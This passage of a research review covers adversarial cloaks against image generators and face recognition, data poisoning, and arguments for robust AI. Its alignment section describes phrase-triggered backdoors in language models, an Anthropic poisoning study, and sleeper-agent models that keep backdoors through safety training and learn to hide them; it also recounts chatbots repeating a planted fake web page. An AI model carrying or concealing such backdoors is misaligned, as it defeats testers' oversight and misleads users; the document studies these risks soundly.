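This calculation counts only exposure. Posting also brings commissions, and an artist might reasonably accept more copying in return for more clients. The calculation also treats every exposed work as equally harmful. Since a copier can fine-tune a model on about 20 pieces, a few more exposed works hardly matter to an artist who already has hundreds of unprotected ones online, but they could make it possible to imitate a beginner who has only a dozen.

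### What users believe and how much they post

The Chicago team replied on the Glaze website that artists know the limits and that the critics perhaps underestimate artists' resilience, but it gave no survey figures. Shan and colleagues report warning users repeatedly, on the download page, on Twitter and by email, that future attacks could defeat Glaze. Those warnings partly support the team's answer, though people skip download pages. The home page carries the same warning, but it also assures readers that screenshots, cropping, compression and added noise don't break Glaze, and calls Glaze the strongest tool of its kind. It lists two known attacks but omits LightShed. A hurried reader could conclude either that Glaze is secure or that it can be defeated.

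In the most relevant survey, *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) questioned 203 artists who share work online. Of these, 169 had acted in response to AI, and 71% of that group used Glaze. Other common steps were posting less and at lower resolution. This suggests that these artists are cautious, although the published figures don't show how many Glaze users had also cut back.

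Liu and colleagues asked mainly about robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away and that crawlers are free to ignore. Among artists who had never heard of it, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Even so, 47% of all the artists had adopted it or were interested in doing so. Many artists will evidently use a measure they don't fully trust, which fits the Chicago team's picture of them. However, Liu and colleagues caution that many artists described the file as "blocking" or "stopping" crawlers, which it cannot do. Shan and Zhao of the Chicago team co-authored the survey, which reached artists through the artists' own social and professional networks. Its reported results don't cover how well artists thought Glaze worked, or for how long.

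Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to judge their imitations, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' limitations. This may be a sign that these artists trusted the tools too much, but they may equally have been loyal to the Chicago team or unwilling to help people who break protections.

There is better evidence that artists change how much they post when the risk seems to change. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied DeviantArt, a large art site that launched an image generator in November 2022 and at first included members' works in its training data by default. Lin compared digital artists with people who make jewellery, dolls and woodwork, whom image generators threaten less, and left out anyone who used AI. After the launch, the digital artists published 21% fewer works a month relative to the craft makers. Digital artists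 who also used Instagram did not cut back there. Artists apparently judge the danger site by site, so a tool that made posting feel safer could plausibly lead them to post more.

*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found that creators on two Chinese platforms became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. The second result comes closest to directly supporting the critics' mechanism. But a ban also removes competition, which matters to artists even when their work isn't copied. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* found that illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, uploaded less after the launch of a prominent image generator, partly because they lost viewers' attention. Reassurance may also work slowly. Lin cites a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose in which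 posting on Lofter fell by 40% to 50% and the drop persisted after the platform withdrew its generator.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people post more after they start cloaking, or asked them what share of copying they expect a cloak to stop. The critics' claim that cloaks don't last is therefore much better supported than their claim that cloaks leave users worse off. A before-and-after comparison wouldn't settle the second claim, because artists probably take up Glaze when they are most worried about AI, which is also when they are most inclined to post less. A tool that encouraged posting could therefore appear to have no effect. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024), a study of online artists, warns against attributing their choices to the release of a particular tool without thorough statistical analysis.

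## The case for AI systems that withstand such attacks

Many computer scientists would worry more about cloaks that worked than about cloaks that failed, which are most critics' main concern. The weakness that lets an illustrator mislead an image generator also exists in software that has to be accurate, so they want models to resist manipulation whoever attempts it. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), robustness covers any input designed to make a system fail, with no exception for people with a good reason.

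### Systems that people depend on

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) note in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that computer vision systems very often begin as a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Systems with purposes as different as spotting pedestrians and spotting tumours can therefore share features and blind spots. A car has to recognise a stop sign with stickers on it, a bank has to flag a fraudulent payment made to look ordinary, and a video site has to catch a banned clip re-edited to avoid detection.

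The hardest case for defenders of protective attacks is child sexual abuse material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists better detection tools and classifiers for such images among its priorities. It also reports steep growth in AI misuse, particularly cyberattacks, sexual abuse material and "nudification" (making fake nude pictures of real people). An abuser or trafficker who altered a picture so that a classifier missed it would be using the same method as a photographer who hides protesters' faces. Albert and colleagues saw the same overlap in face recognition systems as a reason to hesitate before making them harder to fool. One could instead conclude that nobody should be able to fool the software and that the law should decide whom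 it may look for.

This is a good argument for hardening abuse classifiers, but a weaker one against cloaks. A cloak that an artist computes against Stable Diffusion's encoder doesn't help anyone else get a picture past an abuse filter. An abuser would have to make a separate perturbation for that filter, and the basic methods for doing so have been public for more than a decade. In medicine, the danger may be mostly theoretical so far. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to change a diagnosis would find it much easier to alter the patient's record than to tamper with a scan unnoticed.

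### Harm to people who did nothing

A style cloak mainly affects whoever tries to copy the artist, but poisoned works can affect anyone who uses a model trained on them, such as a teacher who asks for a diagram of a heart valve and doesn't notice that it is wrong. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the danger is greatest in hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models often rely on narrower data and get fewer security checks. But a hospital that trains a model only on its own scans wouldn't be exposed to artists' poisoned works unless it built on a general model trained on them.

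The argument is strongest against people who poison data to damage AI in general. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners links to faulty computer code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its organisers say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and the faulty code would not protect any artist's work. If enough of it got through the companies' filters, AI systems could suggest buggy code to programmers, who could pass the bugs on to their own customers.

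False material can also reach users without any training. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page of made-up claims about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claims. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching the web, since companies don't retrain large models overnight. The attack was therefore closer to evasion than to data poisoning, though users are misinformed either way.

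Artists can reply that a company puts its own users at risk when it trains on pictures without permission, and that it could avoid the problem by leaving those pictures out. This argument moves much of the blame to the company, but it doesn't help the teacher with the wrong diagram, who had no say in what the company collected.

AI developers have said little in public about the artists' tools. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Nightshade in 2023. An OpenAI spokesperson later told the magazine that the company keeps working to harden its products against "this type of abuse". 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* took the remark as a sign that the tools work. The remark is weak evidence of that, because the spokesperson declined to discuss data poisoning directly and a company may well prepare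 for attacks that have never hurt it. The harshest label comes from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its entry *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023) treats the practice as an AI incident or hazard, but an AI system wrote the summary, which is not the OECD's official view.

### Models that may not behave as tested

Safety researchers also want robustness because attacks can undermine alignment, which much of their work takes to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). Developers check this largely by testing, but they can test only a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive, and an attacker can search the rest for one that makes the model misbehave. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore,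 Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard image classifier labelled 94.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

Their explanation starts from everything that a network would accept as, say, a cat:

$$\{\,x\in[0,1]^{D} : p(\text{cat}\mid x)>0.9\,\}.$$

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all possible images that the network calls a cat with more than 90% confidence. They sampled the set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was that confident. Most of the results still looked like noise to people. For small colour pictures with 3,072 pixel values, they estimated that the samples varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of one kind of object vary in only 10 or 20. The network's "cats" therefore fill nearly all of image space, and a photo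 of a dog is never far from one of them.

Among 18 networks, those with smaller sets of accepted images tended to resist attack better, as the explanation predicts, but this correlation doesn't show that shrinking the set would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks accepted vastly more images than people would. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment". If researchers can't make a classifier recognize cats the way people do after more than ten years of trying, they may find it even harder to make a general system follow human intentions across every possible request.

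Poisoned training data can also make a model behave differently in use than it did in testing. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees nothing wrong. In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which researchers trained 72 language models of four sizes on partly poisoned text. The poisoned documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest model had about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on proportionally more clean text, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier work had assumed that an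 attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data.

Gibberish is a mild failure, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. Critics of cloaks describe the same second-mover advantage, which in this case is reassuring for the developer.

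Inspection has limits, though. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, and none of the standard kinds of safety training removed them. Training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour even taught the models to hide it better.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. As an example of subversion, they imagine an autonomous weapon with a backdoor that makes it spare any target carrying a certain visual marker. Nightshade is much closer to sabotage, which they consider relatively easy to detect because the model's performance drops. The alignment argument is therefore less about what artists do than about what their success would imply, which is that a company unable to stop altered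 drawings from changing its model probably can't stop a foreign intelligence service either.

### What robustness costs

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which builds the attack into the training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's error, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error, averaged over the training images. Training takes much longer because the computer has to attack the model again at every step. According to Raff and colleagues, it requires 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The finished model is also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, because it does not use weak patterns that help predict the right answer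 but that an attacker can fake. Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to the problem.

They also work out when the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If a successful attack costs $r$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

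$$z=\frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}.$$

With $r=1$ this reduces to $z=pA$. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model needs only about 86.3%. In practice both thresholds are higher, because real robust models still fall to some attacks and the extra training is expensive. A bank with frequent, costly fraud may still benefit from a robust model, but a shop that sorts its own product photos almost certainly won't.

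### Defences outside the model

For most companies, Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model first. A service can require a verified account before anyone may submit images, have people check a random sample of the model's decisions, and retrain often enough that old attacks stop working. In one of their cases, fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a government office's face check and collected $77 million on false invoices. The office could have registered people in person and given each of them a cryptographic key, instead of relying on a more robust face recogniser. In another case, researchers printed a patterned sticker that prevents face recognition when worn on a hat. A human reviewer could crop the sticker out of the picture, and it is conspicuous enough that it tends to attract attention.

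Raff and colleagues suggest defending against poisoning by digitally signing each training image and its label, so that any later change is obvious, and by keeping old copies of the data to return to. They consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company, but that is harder to accept for firms that train on the open web. A signature shows that nobody has altered a picture since the company labelled it, but Nightshade alters the picture before the company receives it. Such firms need to know where their pictures come from. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend this, along with monitoring models in use on the assumption that some tampering will go undetected. Licensing pictures from their makers, as the artists want, would provide much of the necessary information about where the pictures come from.

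Some systems still need robust models. Anyone can buy an antivirus program and study it until they find a way past it, so the maker can't rely on controlling access. Raff and colleagues also cite banks, companies that supply models to other companies, and governments, whose opponents may be other states with enormous resources.

### Whether robustness can serve only good ends

Governments also run many of the systems that people have most reason to hide from. A face recogniser that withstands printed glasses can help police find a kidnapper, but it can also help them make a list of demonstrators. Most researchers who wrote impact statements about attacks and defences in 2020 treated robustness as good in itself, which overlooks its use against demonstrators.

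Adversarial training would be hard to limit to beneficial uses. The method is public and works on any labelled images, so a police contractor can apply it as easily as a hospital can. Vendors could refuse to harden systems for abusive clients, as Albert and colleagues urged, but a client with its own engineers wouldn't need a vendor.

Narrower defences are easier to confine to one use. Raff and colleagues report that developers who build in knowledge of a particular problem can get much stronger protection at lower cost, but a defence built around the structure of malware files does not protect a street camera. Measures outside the model also usually help only those who adopt them. A bank that checks its customers' identity in person makes fraud harder without improving anyone's surveillance software. Police can add such measures too, for instance by having an officer look at anyone a camera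 fails to identify, but doing this for all of a city's cameras would be expensive.

The break-even formula also suggests when a surveillance operator would want a robust model. For a system that is 95% accurate, if missing someone who wears an adversarial pattern is no worse than any other mistake, the limit depends on how many people wear one. If one passer-by in 1,000 does, the operator should give up less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy to defeat the pattern. If one in 20 does, the limit rises to nearly five points, so the operator has more reason to defeat such clothing as it becomes more popular. A government that cares mainly about catching people who hide would accept a much larger loss even when few people wear the patterns.

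## Whether altered photos defeat face recognition

An operator has reason to harden a face recogniser only if cloaked photos can fool an ordinary one, and test results on this vary widely. In 2020 the makers of the cloaking tool Fawkes reported that it worked every time against Microsoft's recognition service. In January 2021 two other researchers found that it never worked. Microsoft had apparently changed its software in between, but the two teams also set up their tests differently, and differences in test setup still account for much of the disagreement in this field.

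### Matching a new photo to stored ones

Engineers call a recognition service's stored photos with known names the gallery, and a new photo of someone to identify the probe. Before comparing them, the service finds the face in the probe, turns and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit at standard positions (a step known as alignment), and crops it. It then looks for the nearest gallery photo in feature space,

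$$i^{*}=\arg\min_{i}\,\big\|\Phi(p)-\Phi(g_i)\big\|_{2},$$

where $p$ is the probe, $g_i$ is the $i$-th gallery photo and $\Phi$ is the feature extractor. The service returns that photo's name only if the distance is below a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 1.0 and the gallery holds one photo each of Ana, Ben and Carla. A street camera photographs Ana, and the new picture is 0.6 from her gallery photo, 1.5 from Ben's and 1.3 from Carla's. The service returns "Ana". Now suppose Ana had cloaked her gallery photo before posting it, and the cloak had moved it to a distance of 1.4 from the street picture. Carla's photo is now the nearest, but 1.3 is above the threshold, so the service returns no match.

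But the service would name Ana again if it also held an uncloaked photo of her at a distance of 0.7, because only the nearest photo counts. She would also appear second on the list if a police officer asked for the three closest faces regardless of the threshold. Raising the threshold to 1.35 wouldn't find her, but it would produce a false match with Carla. Researchers often set $\tau$ so that 1% of pairs of photos showing different people count as matches, a false-accept rate of 1%.

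### Fawkes and LowKey on commercial services

*Fawkes* (2020) introduced a face cloak, which the Chicago laboratory built before Glaze. The program picks a photo of someone else and alters the user's photos so that their features lie close to that person's, while limiting visible change. Its developers designed it to counter a company that trains a model on each person's labelled photos. The model would learn to associate the user's name with the wrong region of feature space, and a clean photo taken later would fall outside that region. The developers reported 100% success against Microsoft Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and Face++, a Chinese service, using photos of one co-author, but conceded that the tool was not future-proof.

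Janssen and Carton (2021), in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, repeated the Azure test. They cloaked 70 of 101 photos of one of themselves and trained Azure on those 70 together with photos of 40 other people. Azure then identified the right person in all 31 remaining photos at every cloak strength they tried. The strongest setting lowered Azure's average confidence from 96.6% to 79.3% and left blue spots on the face that looked like bruises. When they left half the training photos uncloaked and put a medium cloak on the rest, confidence was 95.8%, almost the same as with no cloaks.

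That same month the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had changed Azure's model and seemed to have trained it to resist the released version of Fawkes. If so, a large company had adapted to the tool within months of its release. One person's photos are weak evidence for either side, but 31 failures out of 31 are unlikely to be chance. Janssen and Carton also noted that if a wanted criminal cloaked their photos towards a real person's face, a police system trained on those photos might flag the innocent person.

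Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that Fawkes's commercial tests had used a gallery of only 50 images and counted only the closest match, although police often compile a list of suspects. They also pointed out that the best recognisers don't train on each person. They use a finished feature extractor and simply compare points, as in Ana's case. LowKey therefore has no other person as a destination and just pushes the photo's features away from where they were:

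$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\|_2^2+\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\|_2^2}{\|f_i(A(x))\|_2}\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the original photo, $x'$ is the cloaked one, and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are four recognition networks that LowKey attacks together to improve transfer to other networks. $A$ finds, aligns and crops the face, and including it in the formula lets LowKey account for what a real service does to a photo before recognising it. $G$ blurs the picture slightly, which makes the perturbation consist of broad, smooth changes that blurring can't remove. LPIPS estimates how different the two photos look to a person, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to that difference.

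Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 100 of the celebrities as users and cloaked all of their gallery photos. For the Amazon test, they added a million photos of other people. The table gives the share of the 100 users' unaltered probe photos that each service still identified.

| Cloak on gallery photos | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, among the 50 closest | Microsoft, closest match |
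|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes had some effect on the closest match but almost none on a list of the 50 closest matches, so whether it looked useful could depend on which of the two a test measured. LowKey's results were remarkable for the time, but they apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's services as they were around the start of 2021, and both companies can replace their models at any time.

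### Collectors who retrain and collectors who wait

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the same two tools against opponents who act after the photos are online. They used FaceScrub, a public set of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each test, they treated one celebrity as the user and cloaked 70% of that person's photos, which were all the ones the collector could scrape. The recogniser then tried to name the person in the other 30%, which were left unaltered. They did this for 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates. A higher error rate means better protection.

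The first collector knows about the cloaking tools and can retrain a recogniser to resist them. The tools worked fairly well against an ordinary recogniser called WebFace, which had error rates of 55% to 77% for cloaked users and 8% for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then retrained WebFace on original and cloaked photos of 265 celebrities. The retrained version's error rate for cloaked users it had not trained on was no higher than for the average person. Training against cloaks is much easier than general adversarial training, because the cloak on a saved photo can't change in response.

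A collector can also pick out the cloaked photos. A detector trained on photos of 25 people found 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 other people and almost never flagged a clean one. A detector trained only on photos cloaked with Fawkes did just as well at finding those cloaked with LowKey, but one trained on LowKey photos found only 44% of the Fawkes ones.

The second collector installs newer recognisers as they come out. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only of WebFace, the surrogate model it used to compute the cloaks. An April 2021 update caused a 100% error rate on its own surrogate model and also fooled several older recognisers. But it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier, so a collector with MagFace would not have had to wait for a newer recogniser.

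LowKey held up better, defeating every standard face recogniser in the test, including MagFace. It failed only against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general model for linking pictures with text, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces. This version was wrong on 8% of clean photos and 16% of LowKey users' photos, so LowKey only about doubled its error rate. The researchers knew of no face recognition system built on CLIP at the time, so the evidence that waiting defeats LowKey rests on a recogniser they made themselves, though they did not train it on any cloaked photos.

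The researchers also tested whether perturbations in general become less effective against newer networks. They altered ordinary photographs to fool four networks from around 2015, then tested later networks on them. The alterations reduced the accuracy of a network from the end of 2015 from 76% to 8%. A network from late 2020 had a much smaller but still large drop, from 83% to 57%.

Older photos weaken the protection. The 2021 version of Fawkes had completely defeated one model, but when half of a person's pictures carried the 2020 version and half the 2021 version, that model's error rate was only 6%. A single uncloaked photo in the gallery also weakened the protection considerably, as it did for Ana.

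Robust models are usually less accurate. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also avoided this problem by running MagFace first and using the robust model only when MagFace's confidence was low, which happened for fewer than 2% of clean photos. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone. Their main results also held on PubFig, a second dataset of about 11,000 photos of 150 celebrities.

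The set-up helped the collector in some ways, because celebrities with dozens of clear, correctly labelled photos are easier to recognise than most people, and only one person cloaked at a time. It also helped the user, because the recogniser got only one guess and the photos were already aligned, so the cloaks did not have to survive a service's own cropping and resizing.

### Cloaks against newer recognisers

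Cropping and resizing greatly affect whether an altered photo defeats face recognition. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) checked, mostly by reading released code, how the makers of 13 face protection methods from 2021 to 2026 had tested them. Only the tests for one method, from 2021, found and aligned the face as a working service does. Most of the others gave the recogniser either the whole photo, shrunk to the required size, or a rough crop around the face.

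Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the same cloaked photos against older and newer face recognisers. They counted a photo as protected if the recogniser failed to match it with the person's original. The older recognisers date from 2016 to 2019 and are the ones most of the field tests against. The three newer ones were not used to compute any of the cloaks. SSM-Attack, the team's own method, applies more of its allowed change where it helps most.

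| Cloak | Older recognisers, whole photo | Older recognisers, aligned face | Newer recognisers, whole photo | Newer recognisers, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard many-step attack | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Same attack, computed through alignment | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| SSM-Attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| SSM-Attack, computed through alignment | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

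Alignment weakens a cloak because it resamples the picture. A recogniser takes in a small image, often 112 by 112 pixels, so software computes each of its pixels from several in the photo. Aligning the face first makes it about 1.28 times larger in that small image, and the new pixels come from slightly different places. A fine-grained perturbation can depend so closely on exact pixel positions that shifting it by half a pixel weakened the standard attack by up to 55.5 percentage points. Smoother perturbations lost much less. Cutting away the background weakened SSM-Attack by only 0.4 points.

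Most of the loss disappears when the program that computes the cloak includes the alignment step. LowKey did this in 2021, but most later methods left it out. The usual test even penalised TIP-IM, the one method that had aligned faces properly, which scored 17.8% on that test and 42.9% on a realistic one.

The gap was as wide on commercial services. The standard attack scored 72% in the usual laboratory test but protected only 13.1% of photos on Face++. On Amazon Rekognition, cloaks that scored 100% and 72% in the laboratory protected 18% and 8% of photos. Some of this loss occurs because cloaks ordinarily transfer poorly to an unknown model. But alignment explains a good part of it, since computing the cloaks through alignment raised protection on Face++ by 27 points for one method and 43 for the other. The team has an interest in its own method doing well, although its correction lowered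 that method's score too.

Adversarial make-up puts the perturbation into digitally added cosmetics, which look more natural than noise. Its developers usually measure impersonation, meaning how often a recogniser matches the altered face to another chosen person. Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two such methods, AMT-GAN from 2022 and DiffAM from 2024. Both used match thresholds that researchers had been copying from one another since 2021. On whole photos, these thresholds accepted 2.3% to 5.4% of pairs of different people as matches instead of the intended 1%, which makes impersonation look easier than it is. With corrected thresholds, AMT-GAN's success fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. DiffAM's own paper reports about 76%, and Parlayıcı and colleagues could not explain most of that difference, so their rerun may understate how well the method works. Impersonation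 is also a poor guide to privacy, because an altered photo can fail to match the chosen person and still avoid being matched to its real subject, or it can match both.

*Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness that these tests did not cover. Face search engines such as PimEyes let anyone upload a photo and find others of the same person, and a stalker may well upload one that is already cloaked. Earlier cloaks move all of a person's photos to nearly the same place in feature space, so a search with one cloaked photo easily finds the other cloaked photos in the search engine's database. Protego learns one pattern per user, fits it to the face in three dimensions to match each pose, and spreads the user's photos apart in feature space instead of moving them together.

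They measured recall by searching the gallery with a probe photo. If the gallery held 50 photos of someone, they retrieved the 50 closest matches and counted how many were right. In a gallery of about 41,000 photos, recall for 20 celebrities was 71.7% with no protection, at most 1.05% when only the probe or only the gallery photos were cloaked, and 18.1% when both were. The 18.1% result is at least twice as good as those of the earlier methods they compared. But a stalker may need only one correct result, and at that rate a search for an actor with 92 photos in the gallery would still return about 17.

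Protego's test conditions were also fairly favourable. The recogniser was mediocre, since the best of the ten available found 97.4% of the unprotected photos. Protego computed the patterns on the other nine, several of which shared the tested one's design or training data. According to Parlayıcı and colleagues, Protego's test code crops the face without aligning it.

*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) argues that perturbations cannot reliably protect people's faces and proposes generating a new version of the face instead. Friends would still recognise it, but software could not extract an identity from it.

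### Models that learn a name

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can identify people without a gallery. Someone with a grudge could fine-tune an open model on a few photos of a person, captioned with the person's name, and put the model online. Anyone who showed it another photo of that person could learn their name and perhaps who their spouse was.

In *DP2-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA, a small open model, on photos of people and tested a cloak against it. Their basic test used ten people with about 25 photos each. After fine-tuning on clean photos, the model revealed the right identity 94% of the time, even when asked only to describe the picture. When every training photo was cloaked, the rate fell to 2%. When four in five were cloaked, it was 51%, so here too a few clean pictures undo much of the protection. Purifying the cloaked photos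 before fine-tuning raised the rate from 2% to as much as 28%. Heavy blurring raised it to 32%, but part of that was not recognition, because the model had started to repeat what it had memorised whatever picture it received.

These results are promising only for someone who knows which model the attacker will use. Miao and colleagues also protected photos against Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but they computed separate cloaks for each model.

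### What a fair test would need

BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) recommended Fawkes as a free way to hide from recognition systems, though the app was last updated in May 2022, when it had more than 840,000 downloads. BGR warned that it is unclear how well Fawkes works against modern AI, and suggested that readers test this by giving a chatbot the original and cloaked versions of a photo and asking whether they show the same person. The OECD's *Fawkes* entry also lists the app in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

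Asking a chatbot whether a cloaked photo and its original show the same person reveals very little about whether the cloak works. The two files are copies of one picture, with the same clothes and background, so the chatbot could answer "yes" without looking at the face. A "no" would not show how Clearview's recogniser would respond. A useful test has to search for a cloaked photo in a gallery that contains clean photos of the same person from other days and photos of many other people, and count the cloak as having failed if the person appears on the shortlist. Cherepanova and colleagues did this in 2021. Parlayıcı and colleagues did so only in part, using up to nine other photos of each person but without a large number of other people in the gallery.

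Testers should put the photos through the same steps as a working service does, and set the threshold using pairs of photos of different people processed the same way. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that whole photos of different people look more alike to a recogniser than aligned faces do, because they share backgrounds and framing, so a threshold that suits one kind of input is wrong for the other. They also recommend reporting how similar two photos are, and not only whether they match, since a success rate close to 0% or 100% can hide a change. When they varied the strength of the standard attack, the gap between the usual test and the realistic one ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points, but the underlying change in similarity ranged only from 0.028 to 0.037 on a scale where identical photos score 1.

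Testers should choose recognisers that are newer than the cloak and not closely related to the models used to compute it, and should train at least one of them on the tool's output. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both newer recognisers and ones trained on cloaked photos, but they used 2021 models and photos that were already aligned. Parlayıcı and colleagues used realistic alignment and newer models, but did not test a recogniser trained on cloaked faces. Testers should also include cloaked probes, as Protego did, and a gallery in which some of the person's photos are clean, as is the case for most people.

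Results should also be reported per person rather than per photo. If each of someone's 20 gallery photos had a 95% chance of escaping a match, independently of the others, all 20 would escape only about 36% of the time. LowKey would be a good tool to test first, because its makers designed it to survive alignment and it beat every standard recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried. Parlayıcı and colleagues left it out of their survey because its makers have not released the source code, but a test of this kind needs only the photos the tool produces.

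## How altered images are meant to stop style copying and photo editing

A tool that protects against style copying or photo editing has to spoil the new picture the software generates, whereas a face cloak works if software fails to identify the person in a photo. Most tools of the first kind target latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. A perturbation can mislead the encoder, which produces the latent, or the denoiser, which predicts the noise in the latent. *DCT-Shield* (2025) sorts earlier tools by whether they attack the encoder, the denoiser or both.

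### The encoder and the denoiser

An encoder attack makes the model store the image as something else:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x_T)\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $x_T$ is an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square. If the attack succeeds, software that edits a photo of a woman on a beach starts from numbers that describe something closer to the grey square. The attack needs fairly little computation because it involves only one network. Liang and Wu (2023) point out in *Mist* that most fine-tuning methods leave the encoder unchanged, so the cloak still applies to the copier's model after fine-tuning.

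A denoiser attack makes training on the image go wrong:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\,\big\|\eta-\eta_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to the same limit,}$$

where $z_t$ now comes from the altered picture $x+\delta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random choices of $t$ and $\eta$. The rest is the denoiser's error in guessing the noise, which training normally makes small. The perturbation makes it large, so a copier's fine-tuning adjusts the model to fit the odd patterns in the altered pictures and gets worse at reproducing the clean subject. The difficulty is that fine-tuning changes the denoiser's weights $\theta$, so a perturbation fitted to the public model may not suit the model the copier ends up with.

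### How Glaze works

Glaze attacks the feature extractor, which in Stable Diffusion is the encoder, but aims to change only the features that represent style. Shan and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation affecting every feature of a painting would waste most of the permitted change on objects and their positions, which don't matter for copying style. But nobody can list the features that make up a style, which may be mostly colours in one painting and mostly shapes in another. Glaze avoids having to list them by comparing two pictures with the same content but different styles.

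The program first chooses a target style. It measures the distance in feature space between the artist's work and each of a set of candidate styles. The 2023 tests used 1,119 candidates, each with a description such as "Impressionism painting by Monet". The program discards the nearer half and the farthest quarter, then picks one of the rest at random. A target too close to the artist's own style would be useless, because someone copying an Impressionist might not notice a slight shift toward Fauvism. Artists get the most protection if they use the same target for all their work.

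Next, an image generator repaints the artwork in the target style. A charcoal portrait might become an oil painting in the manner of Van Gogh, with the same sitter in the same pose. Nobody sees this copy. It only serves as the destination for the last step, in which Glaze computes the cloak:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big\|_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\;0\big).$$

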